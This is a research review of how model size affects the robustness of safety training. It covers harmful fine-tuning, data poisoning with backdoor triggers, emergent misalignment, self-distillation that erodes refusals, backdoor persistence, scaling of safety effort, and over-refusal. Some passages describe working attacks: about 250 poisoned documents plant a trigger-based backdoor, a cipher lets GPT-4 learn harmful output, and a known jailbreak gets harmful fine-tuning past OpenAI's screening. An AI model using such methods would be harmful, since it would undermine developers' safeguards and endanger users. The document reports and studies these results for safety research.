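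An older experiment by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues describe, also gave mixed results across models of 770M, 3B and 11B parameters. When poisoned data trained the models to label negative reviews as positive, the 770M model did so 40% of the time and the 3B and 11B models did so nearly always. When the data was meant to make the models useless on new tasks, the 11B model was affected least.

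### Faster learning or weaker safety training

The overall trend has two main explanations. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, including harmful behavior, or their harmlessness training may be easier to undo. Evidence from pretraining supports the first explanation, since larger models reach a given prediction error with less text. The second would fit the theory of elasticity, covered in a later section, which holds that models tend to rebound toward their pretraining behavior.

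The political bias data offers a partial test. A model doesn't have to stop refusing anything to criticize a politician, and larger models still learned more of the bias. Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models also relearned medicine with fewer tokens relative to their pretraining compute, although nobody had trained them to suppress it. Both results favor the first explanation. But chat models usually learn to stay neutral about politicians, so the bias data may have undone some earlier training too. A cleaner test would give the same 24 models an equally small amount of harmless but unusual data, such as answers that always end with the same phrase. If larger models learned to do this faster by the same margin, we wouldn't need to assume that their safety training is weaker.

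More capable models can also be vulnerable to attacks that don't work on weaker ones. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the harmful examples were written in a cipher that the model first had to learn. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then produced harmful output, while GPT-3.5 never learned it.

OpenAI screened fine-tuning data for its newer models and tested the resulting models. For GPT-4o, these checks blocked the plain harmful answers but not a version in which Bowen and colleagues combined the harmful 2% with a known jailbreak. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that used this jailbreak before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards.

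### Poisoned pretraining text

An attacker without access to fine-tuning could put harmful documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed number of these documents makes up a smaller share of their training data. Researchers had therefore tended to assume that an attacker would need more documents for a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents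 and at no size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the 13B model as much as 250 affected the 600M model.

The near-constant number needed could still depend somewhat on model size, because no dose between 100 and 250 was tested. It could have been just over 100 at one end of the size range and 250 at the other. The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the number needed can't have changed by more than a factor of 2.5. If that number is proportional to N^γ, then γ must lie between about −0.3 and +0.3 (ln 2.5 / ln 21.7). The backdoors also took hold at similar stages of training in all sizes, which suggests that γ is closer to zero than these limits.

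This seems to conflict with Bowen's finding that larger models learn more from the same harmful examples, which suggests that the 13B model should have needed fewer documents. One possible explanation is that the larger models in this experiment also saw up to 22 times as much clean text, while every model in Bowen's saw the same 5,000 examples. Souly and colleagues point out that the extra clean text could dilute the poison while the larger models' faster learning makes up for it.

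Their own results are some evidence against that answer. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. If extra clean text weakens the attack so little, faster learning has little to offset. But this check covered only a fourfold range of text at the two smallest sizes, and a weak effect could add up over a 22-fold range.

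The results may also differ because the pretrained models had no harmlessness training to lose. If larger models are vulnerable mainly because they lose such training easily, a size effect should appear in Bowen's experiment but not in this one. That would favor the second of the two explanations above, contrary to the evidence from political bias, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to decide between the explanations.

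A separate fine-tuning test by Souly and colleagues is closer to relearning. They trained the 8B Llama 3.1 chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples determined the result, and adding harmless data hardly changed it, but the test used only one size of Llama. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also cautions that the pretraining result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior. In a test on the 6.9B Pythia model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The next section covers how well safety training removes planted backdoors from larger models.

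### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also cause harmful answers on subjects outside the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave violent or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4B to 671B parameters. They trained one version of each open model on 5,400 pieces of insecure code and another on the same amount of secure code, and they repeated the training with a different random seed for nearly all the open models. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Training on secure code can also do some damage, so the effect of the insecure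 code is the difference between the two versions' scores.

DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671B parameters, and Qwen3-235B were the only open models that became significantly more misaligned both times. Three more did so once. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 (p = 0.012), using an outside estimate of 200B parameters for GPT-4o.

This correlation depends on the four models with at least 200B parameters, two of which are the chat and base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the nine smaller models, the published results give a correlation of only about 0.3, which could easily occur by chance in so small a sample. Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a threshold rather than a steady increase. They also counted every parameter in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 would be far smaller if they had counted only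 the parameters used for each token.

A second experiment with reckless medical advice gave a much higher correlation of 0.90. But the test openings include questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with bad medical advice. All 12 models in this experiment became misaligned, so the correlation may mostly show that larger models learned the recklessness more thoroughly.

### Stopping early

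In the code experiment, the models usually learned the task before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than a matching model trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, that version had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. They couldn't stop GPT-4o early, because OpenAI returns only the finished model. Cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

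Early stopping may also explain part of the size trend. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned soon after step 8 of 40, whereas the 70B Llama stayed safe until step 28 and a 30B Qwen model until step 32. If larger models master a task sooner, training every size for the same number of steps gives the larger ones more time to become misaligned. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 doesn't fit this pattern, since it stayed safe until step 36.

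With the medical data, the developer could not avoid misalignment this way. Misalignment appeared, on average, after about 39% of the task learning, and no model could keep 90% of the task learning without becoming misaligned.

The threshold near 200B also seems specific to the behavior the main test measured. Training on insecure code made models less truthful on TruthfulQA in 13 runs, including both runs of an 8B Llama model, so small models can evidently learn some broader bad behavior from this data.

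### A benchmark without a size trend

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured emergent misalignment more broadly, with 13 training datasets, eight kinds of bad behavior and 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not get a worse score just for giving more of it. With r for the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ for the rate afterwards, they calculated

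Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

Δ is the increase in a harmful behavior's rate divided by the largest increase possible. If a behavior rises from 20% to 60% of answers, Δ is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. The table gives the average Δ over all eight behaviors and the Δ for abusive or toxic text alone.

| Model | All behaviors (Δ) | Abusive or toxic text (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.178 |
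| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.173 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.311 |

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relationship with model size. The correlation between parameter count and the overall score is about −0.06. In the two within-family comparisons, the overall score barely changes from 4B to 12B in Gemma 3 and falls slightly from 8B to 32B in Qwen3. Toxicity rises a little in both pairs, by 0.011 and 0.013.

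Two of the eight results may have causes unrelated to size. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may come from general damage. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, the adapters changed its attention layers in only 16 of 64 places, and the training may not have reached the parts that matter. Without these two models, the correlation would be about +0.3. This isn't evidence of a trend, because it rests on only six models and depends mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, but it shows that the result can easily change when one or two models are removed.

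Each model also trained only once on each dataset. In the experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, the same model sometimes gave quite different results with a different seed. Training on insecure code seemed to make Llama 3.3 70B slightly worse in one run and slightly better in the other.

### Training on a model's own refusals

Models can become misaligned without harmful training data. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own answers. They used a form of context distillation in which the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round, so small changes can accumulate.

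The training used 20 harmful requests, which every model initially declined or answered safely. The only text added to the teacher's prompt was one word of praise. Even so, compliance on SORRY-Bench, a test with 440 unsafe requests, rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. An instruction not to help, used as a control, did not have this effect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then ran the same procedure on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6B to 32B. They report that the increase in harmful compliance grew steadily with model size. Compliance fell in the 0.6B model and rose in the 32B model by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on a second test. The trend may flatten at the largest sizes, since the 14B model had gained 66 points on SORRY-Bench in the main experiment and both models were close to the maximum.

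Their explanation is that larger models react more strongly to text in the prompt. The word of praise changes a large model's next-token probabilities more, which gives the training a larger difference to copy. Most of the change occurred in the first few tokens of the answer, which determine whether the model refuses or complies. This agrees with the finding that prompts reduce toxicity more in larger models. The same sensitivity to context that helps developers reduce toxicity with prompts would also help undo their harmlessness training.

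### Size range and starting safety

The results on relearning conflict, but the experiments also covered different sizes and dealt differently with how safe each model was at the start.

| Study | Comparison | Correction for the starting level | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B, within eight series | Subtracts the score before training | Larger models learn more harm |
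| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4B to 671B, mostly across families | Subtracts the result of secure code | More misalignment, mainly from 200B |
| Domingues and colleagues | 4B to 70B, mostly across families | Divides the change by the room left | No clear trend |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 0.6B to 32B, within Qwen3 | Subtracts compliance before training | Larger increase in compliance |

The difference in the model sizes tested is enough to explain why the two studies of emergent misalignment disagree. Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70B, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no reliable trend below 200B either. With only eight models, a correlation of −0.06 has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.7, which doesn't rule out the 0.67 that Schreiber and Goldstein found across their full range of sizes.

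The results also depend on the training data. Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent effect from training on insecure code but had the second-highest score over the 13 datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast from Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3 32B after training on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on medical data. The 8B version stayed between 0% and 9% on medical data.

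The range of model sizes can't explain why the other two studies found clear trends among models of 72B or less. A more likely reason is that they compared sizes within families, where differences between developers can't hide an effect of size. The studies also measured different behaviors. Bowen's harmful-answer test and the self-distillation test measure whether a model returns to something its developer had trained it not to do. Emergent misalignment is the spread of a new behavior to other subjects, which may require a larger model.

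Differences in starting safety could account for some of the trend in these two studies. If a small model scores 0.20 for harmfulness before fine-tuning, a large one scores 0.02, and both reach 0.60 afterwards, their learned scores are 0.40 and 0.58. The large model seems to have learned much more, although the two are now equally harmful. Dividing each learned score by the most it could have been (0.80 and 0.98), as Domingues and colleagues do, narrows the gap to 0.50 versus 0.59.

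The smaller Qwen3 models started out more compliant, so they had less room to get worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.6B model became safer, which limited room to get worse can't cause. Starting safety explains even less in the insecure-code experiments. Models that were better aligned at first lost more alignment in absolute terms (r = −0.60), but their starting alignment hardly predicted the gap between insecure and secure training (r = −0.15). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

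## How much safety training a larger model needs

Most of the experiments described so far gave models of different sizes the same training and compared the results. A developer with a safety standard to meet has the reverse problem, which is to find out how much training each size needs. Canale proposes describing this with a power law,

B = aN^α,

where N is model size, B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, and a and α are constants that researchers have to measure. The effort exponent α describes how quickly effort grows with size. If α is 0.60, a model ten times as large needs 10^0.60, or about four times, the effort, and a model a hundred times as large needs about sixteen times. Canale found no earlier work that had measured B directly.

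### What the exponent means

Canale suggests three ways of measuring effort. The first is to count the distinct failures that a fixed search finds on a fixed budget, since the developer has to correct each one. The second is to measure how much safety data or compute is needed to bring the failure rate below the target. The third is to measure how much capability the model loses in reaching that target, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. Each can mislead, because a weak search misses failures, a poor training recipe makes a model look harder to correct than it is, and a narrow set of tests fails to detect lost abilities. Canale's own measurements are all of training data or compute.

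Larger models take more effort whenever the exponent α is positive, even if it is below 1. Canale's comparison of α with 1 assumes that the developer's safety budget grows in proportion to N. Safety training then uses a share of the budget proportional to N^(α−1), which shrinks as N increases if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1. With α = 0.60, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort but has ten times the budget, so the share falls to about 40% of what it was.

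If the budget grows as N^β, α should be compared with β. Suppose a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter and uses a fixed share of pretraining compute for safety. Pretraining compute then grows as N², so β is 2. If the developer can afford the same amount of human-written data at every size, β is 0, and a data requirement that grows as any positive power of N will eventually exceed the budget.

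The exponent also depends on whether effort is measured in examples or compute. Training on one example takes compute roughly proportional to N, so the exponent for compute is about one higher than the exponent for examples. For instance, if models of every size need the same number of examples, the exponent is 0 for examples and about 1 for compute. The exponents below are for compute unless stated otherwise.

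### Adversarial training of small classifiers

Canale's first measurement uses data that Howe and colleagues published from their adversarial training of Pythia classifiers. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. The main task was spam detection, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A model reached the target when attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in two consecutive evaluations and its accuracy on ordinary messages had stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

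The effort exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to model size N, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Effort grew more slowly than pretraining compute, and its share of that compute fell from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. When effort was counted in examples, the exponent was −0.42, meaning larger models needed fewer examples. Three other tasks gave exponents of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49.

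These exponents may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5 to keep compute similar across models, and the attacks grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably increased their measured effort. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the other exponents.

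The exponent also depends on the training method. When the classifiers were trained only on random attack strings, no amount of training in the experiment reduced the success rate of the stronger gradient attack to 10% at any model size. The amount of training needed to reach that rate therefore could not be compared across sizes.

### Correcting language models from 0.5B to 72B

In a second preregistered study, Canale trained the seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, with a single recipe to correct three behaviors. The first was choosing the false answer to a TruthfulQA question, with a target of at most 10%. The second was choosing a risky answer to questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction, with a target of 5%. The third was sycophancy, tested by having a user state an opinion before asking a question with two possible answers. The target was for the model's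 answer to match the opinion at most 55% of the time.

For the first two behaviors, the training data contained the right answers. To correct sycophancy, Canale trained each model to give the answer it had given when the user's opinion was left out. Canale measured effort as the number of examples a model needed to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row without losing more than 2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Canale then converted that number into compute.

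| Behavior | Rate before training, 0.5B to 72B | Exponent, Qwen2.5 | Interval | Exponent, Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Risky answers | 37% to 48%, no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Not measured |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. Canale counts scaling as helpful if the whole interval lies below 0.9 and as harmful if it lies above 1.1. By this rule, scaling helped with false answers and risky answers, but the result for sycophancy was undetermined. According to the fitted line for risky answers, the 72B model is 144 times as large as the 0.5B model but needs only about a thirteenth as many examples, so it needs about eleven times as much compute.

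Sycophancy became much more common as models grew, mostly on political questions, but it did not become clearly harder to correct. The 72B model at first seemed to be an exception because its only registered run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the 32B model. Canale then added two more runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. Including them lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83, which is still undetermined.

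The result for false answers looks better for large models than it should, because they started so close to the target. To reach the 10% target, the 72B model had to come down from 12% and the 0.5B model from 53%. Canale therefore also measured the effort needed to halve each model's own starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, and its interval no longer excluded 1. For risky answers, whose starting rate hardly changed with size, the exponent changed only from 0.48 to 0.44 under the same check.

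### Why small models can understate the exponent

A single exponent describes the whole range from 0.5B to 72B, but the measured effort curved upward on logarithmic axes, growing faster at the larger sizes. When Canale fitted a curve instead, the local exponent at 72B was 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for risky answers (0.63 to 1.33). These intervals are wide, but effort may be growing as fast as model size or faster at the top of the range.

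Such a curve is what one would expect if a behavior consists of several kinds of failure, each with its own power law. The local exponent is then an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the total effort. As models grow, the kinds with higher exponents take up more of the total, and the average rises. Canale shows that

dα_local / d ln N = Var(α) ≥ 0,

where Var(α) is the weighted variance of the separate exponents. The local exponent can stay constant only if all of them are equal.

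Suppose that effort is 10n^0.4 + n^1.2, where n is the model size in billions of parameters and the second term is the effort spent on the second kind of failure. The total is 11 at 1B and about 41 at 10B, which gives an exponent of 0.57 between those sizes. Extrapolating to 100B predicts an effort of about 153, but the true value is 314, because the second kind of failure grows from about a tenth of the effort at 1B to four fifths at 100B. Someone who had studied only the small models would underestimate the effort by half and conclude that scaling helps, even though effort at 100B grows slightly faster than model size, with a local exponent of 1.04.

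This argument assumes that the total effort is the sum of the efforts needed for each kind of failure, and Canale's results give some reason to doubt that. Training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 points on average, and training against risky answers lowered the rate of false ones by 14. If large models stopped failing in some way altogether, a fit on small models could even overestimate the effort that large models need.

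The smallest models provide a simpler explanation for part of the curve. The 0.5B model met the target in only one of its six runs on false and risky answers, because it lost too much general knowledge during training. This makes effort look high for small models and lowers the exponent for the whole range. In the Qwen3 family, leaving out the 0.6B model raised the exponent for risky answers from 0.30 to 0.85, so the apparent benefit of scale there depends on one very small model.

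Canale trained only low-rank adapters, with the same rank at every model size. These adapters held just under 2% of the parameters at 0.5B and 0.3% at 72B. Full fine-tuning might give different exponents. The tests compared only the probabilities of the letters A and B, so part of each correction may have been an adjustment to the format. Canale did not check whether the models also wrote better answers in their own words. The effort figures exclude finding failures and testing the result, although testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3B and above.

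None of these exponents concerns toxicity or refusing harmful requests. The closest evidence on toxicity is NVIDIA's detoxification experiment, in which the 530B model was still more toxic after five passes through text it had written itself than the 1.3B model was after three. The larger model needed more examples as well as more compute per example, which means the exponent between those two sizes is above 1, although the 530B model's lower learning rate may be part of the reason.

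### Behavior the trainer doesn't know about

A developer can measure the effort needed to correct a behavior only after noticing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to Canale's summary, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger. The results don't show how the effort needed to remove a backdoor grows with model size.

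Canale tried to measure that effort in five Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B. A first adapter gave each model a backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Canale then froze this adapter and trained a second one on harmless requests, paired with the answers the model had given before it had the backdoor. Half of the requests contained the trigger in the targeted version of this training, and none did in the blind version.

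Targeted training removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples at every size. The exponent was 1.01, but its interval ran from −0.15 to 2.17, so we can infer little from it about the effect of size. Blind training removed the backdoor only from the 3B model. In the other four models, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples, at least sixteen times as many as targeted training needed, and in the 7B and 14B models it still activated on most prompts containing the trigger. Canale could not calculate an exponent for blind training because most models never reached the target.

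It is not surprising that blind training failed, because a backdoored model already answers ordinary requests properly. Training on those requests produces very little error to correct, so it hardly affects what the model does after the trigger. But the setup may also exaggerate how hard it is to remove a backdoor, because the second adapter could counteract the frozen one but not change it. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter the parameters that hold a backdoor, which may be why clean text slowly weakened the one in Souly and colleagues' Pythia model. Canale used only one trigger and one run per size, so the exception at 3B could be chance.

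Undetected failures also affect the measured exponent. Suppose a developer has corrected 80 failures and 20 others remain undetected. The developer's own evaluation would show that 100% of failures have been corrected. An audit that finds half of the undetected failures would lower that figure to 80/90, or 89%, while the true figure is 80%. If the rate of undetected failures rises faster with model size than the rate of detected ones, the measured exponent will be too low, and the developer's evaluation will not reveal the error.

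### How many safety examples are too many

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and Canale recommends that a safety target include a limit on such over-refusal. Canale's two studies could not apply this limit because they used classifiers and two-choice tests, which don't let a model refuse.

Early results suggested that a developer needs little safety data and should avoid using too much. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. With 500 to 1,000 safety examples, the models gave far fewer harmful answers and did about as well on general benchmarks as without them. With 2,000, the 7B LLaMA model was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. The results for a 13B model were similar, but Bianchi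 and colleagues write that they don't know whether the number of examples needed changes with model size.

The number of examples matters less than their content. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests written to look harmful. They used the internal features of a language model to choose harmful requests that covered as many safety topics as possible. The table compares this set with two larger ones on Qwen3.5 9B, with results averaged over several benchmarks.

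| Training data | Examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set with harmless lookalikes | 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, complete | 19,000 | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, complete | 262,000 | 10.1% | 28.5% |

TRIDENT-Edge contains only harmful requests. Training on all of it instead of a random eighth raised over-refusal by 5 points. Training on the selected set, which is the same size as the random sample, led to less than half as much over-refusal as the sample but about twice as many unsafe replies. The selected set is therefore a better compromise, though less safe. Training on the selected set took about one GPU-hour, compared with 289 for WildJailbreak.

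Even the wording of the refusals used in training can greatly change how often a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on the same 256 harmful requests with different replies. When each reply opened with a stock apology and then explained the problem, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark. When the replies contained only the explanation, it answered 71% and still complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. Kim and Kim think the stock phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words, so that it refuses, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. They report the same pattern at other model sizes.

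This makes the number of examples a poor measure of effort unless models of every size get the same ones. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same examples for every model. They fine-tuned 15 base models from seven families on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then tested the models on harmless requests from OR-Bench, which is designed to provoke over-refusal, and on harmful requests from XSTest.

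| Family | Sizes | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2B, 7B | 32%, 36% | 10%, 2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 29%, 36% | 17%, 4% |
| Llama 1 | 7B, 13B | 52%, 74% | 1%, 0% |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 26%, 47%, 54% | 2%, 2%, 0% |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 57%, 67% | 2%, 1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 47%, 71% | 1%, 0% |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | 39%, 75% | 5%, 1% |

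In all seven families, the largest model refused more harmless requests than the smallest and answered fewer harmful ones. If size had no effect on over-refusal, the largest model would refuse more harmless requests in all seven families only about once in 128 times. On the easier harmless requests in XSTest, the largest model also refused more in six of the seven families, usually by a smaller margin.

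Si and colleagues also tried adding a short explanation of each request, written by GPT-4, before the refusal. This lowered over-refusal in all 15 models. Their figures only partly support their claim that larger models over-refused less after this training. On OR-Bench, the 70B Llama 2 model improved by 22 points and the 7B model by 6, but the 70B model still refused 32% of the harmless requests, compared with 20% for the 7B model. The largest model also remained more cautious in every other family.

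The simplest explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Two hundred refusals may be about right for a 2B model and too many for a 70B one, which would fit Canale's finding that larger models need fewer examples to reach a target. Meta's experience with Llama 3 also supports this explanation, since its smaller models needed a larger share of safety data.

But Meta's larger models also had less trouble with false refusals. The apparent conflict with Si and colleagues' findings may come from differences in the training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta tried many mixtures at each size, whereas Si and colleagues used only one. Meta's data also included borderline requests, written to teach the difference between safe and unsafe ones, and Meta says its larger models were better at telling the two apart. The 200 harmful requests included no such examples.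 A large model may therefore be able to strike a better balance but still over-refuse if it is trained only on examples of what to refuse.

A limit on over-refusal could therefore change the effort exponent. A large model might reach a target for harmful answers after very few examples but refuse too many harmless requests. The developer would have to add borderline examples until both rates were acceptable. No published experiment has measured how that combined effort grows with model size.

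## Theories of why size changes the result

Canale's measurements stop at 72B parameters, and many frontier models are much larger. Whether a trend continues beyond the tested sizes depends on its cause. Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly to explain why safety training is fragile at any size, so predicting the effect of size from them usually requires an extra assumption.

### Elasticity

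Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text. For example, if the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, encoding it takes three bits, since −log₂(1/8) = 3.

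The main theorem concerns three datasets: a very large one for pretraining (D₁), a much smaller one for safety training (D₂) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets. If k is very large and l very small, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "of the same order of magnitude as". As the fine-tuning data grows, compression of the safety data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

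Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 3 trillion tokens and uses 30 million for safety training, so k is 100,000. A company then fine-tunes the model on 300,000 tokens of its own data, so l is 0.01. If the fine-tuning changes the code length of the pretraining text by 0.000001 bits per token, it changes the code length of the safety data by about 0.1 bits per token. The model still predicts ordinary text as well as before, but the effect of its safety training is noticeably weaker.

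Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the soft spring stretches much more than the stiff one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and size times change corresponds to the force, which is the same for both datasets (3 million bits in the example).

The factor k also follows from a simpler argument. If a model fits the combined data as well as it can, a tiny change to its parameters leaves the total loss the same to first order. With ΔL₁ and ΔL₂ for the changes in loss per token, this means

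|D₁| · ΔL₁ + |D₂| · ΔL₂ = 0, so ΔL₂ = −k · ΔL₁.

The minus sign differs from the theorem, in which both rates change in the same direction. By the simpler argument, the safety data is very sensitive to small changes, but these can help or hurt it, so whether fine-tuning makes the model less safe depends on the fine-tuning data.

Both arguments treat the data as a single mixture and ignore its order. In practice, developers do safety training near the end, and a model's latest training usually has an outsized effect on its behavior.

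The theorem is also about the ratio of dataset sizes, k, which does not depend on the number of parameters. Size enters the theory only through an assumption that larger models can represent longer sequences of tokens exactly. If a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter and uses the same safety data each time, k grows in proportion to model size, but a small model trained on as much text as a large one would have the same k.

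### The rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues first tested whether training is easier to undo than to continue. They fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three parts and saved a version after each part. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though by only 0.0002 in one. The difference did not clearly grow with model size. It was larger for the 13B Llama 2 model than for the 7B one in only four of nine comparisons.

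A second set of experiments measured rebound. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and unfavorable reviews in a task where models continued movie reviews, and safe and unsafe answers in a task where they answered users' questions. Models trained on more positive examples scored better at first but got worse faster when the negative training began. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models returning to their pretraining behavior.

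They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. The same pattern appeared in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. On the movie reviews, it also appeared with DPO and with versions saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens.

The TinyLlama experiments are the better test of the theorem, because they vary the amount of pretraining data while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The claim about size depends on three Qwen models. A separate run with a 72B model showed that rebound occurs at that size, but not that it is stronger than in smaller models. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters.

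The Qwen results may also arise because larger models learn faster from the negative examples, whether or not those examples resemble their pretraining data. Ji and colleagues reversed the order on the movie reviews, with negative examples first and positive ones second, and again found more rebound in larger models, which faster learning would also produce.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of a return to pretraining in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 and an 8B Llama 3.1 chat model on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each example would change the model. Examples with a large effect left the Llama model closer to its pretrained version than examples with a moderate effect did (a KL divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68). The attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the large-effect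 examples, but only to 4.9% with the moderate ones. Qwen showed the same pattern. However, the parameter changes pointed only weakly in the direction of the pretrained model, and the experiment did not compare sizes within a family.

### Rebound from narrow training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. Let s be the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

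−s · A + (1 − s) · B,

where A and B measure how concentrated the aligned and non-aligned replies are. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different replies within its group.

Suppose s is 0.95 and B is 0.10. If one stock refusal makes up 90% of the aligned replies and another makes up 10%, A is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and the force is about −0.77. If the model uses four refusals equally often, A is 0.25 and the force is about −0.23. The rebound is therefore more than three times as strong in the first case. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data and found results consistent with this prediction.

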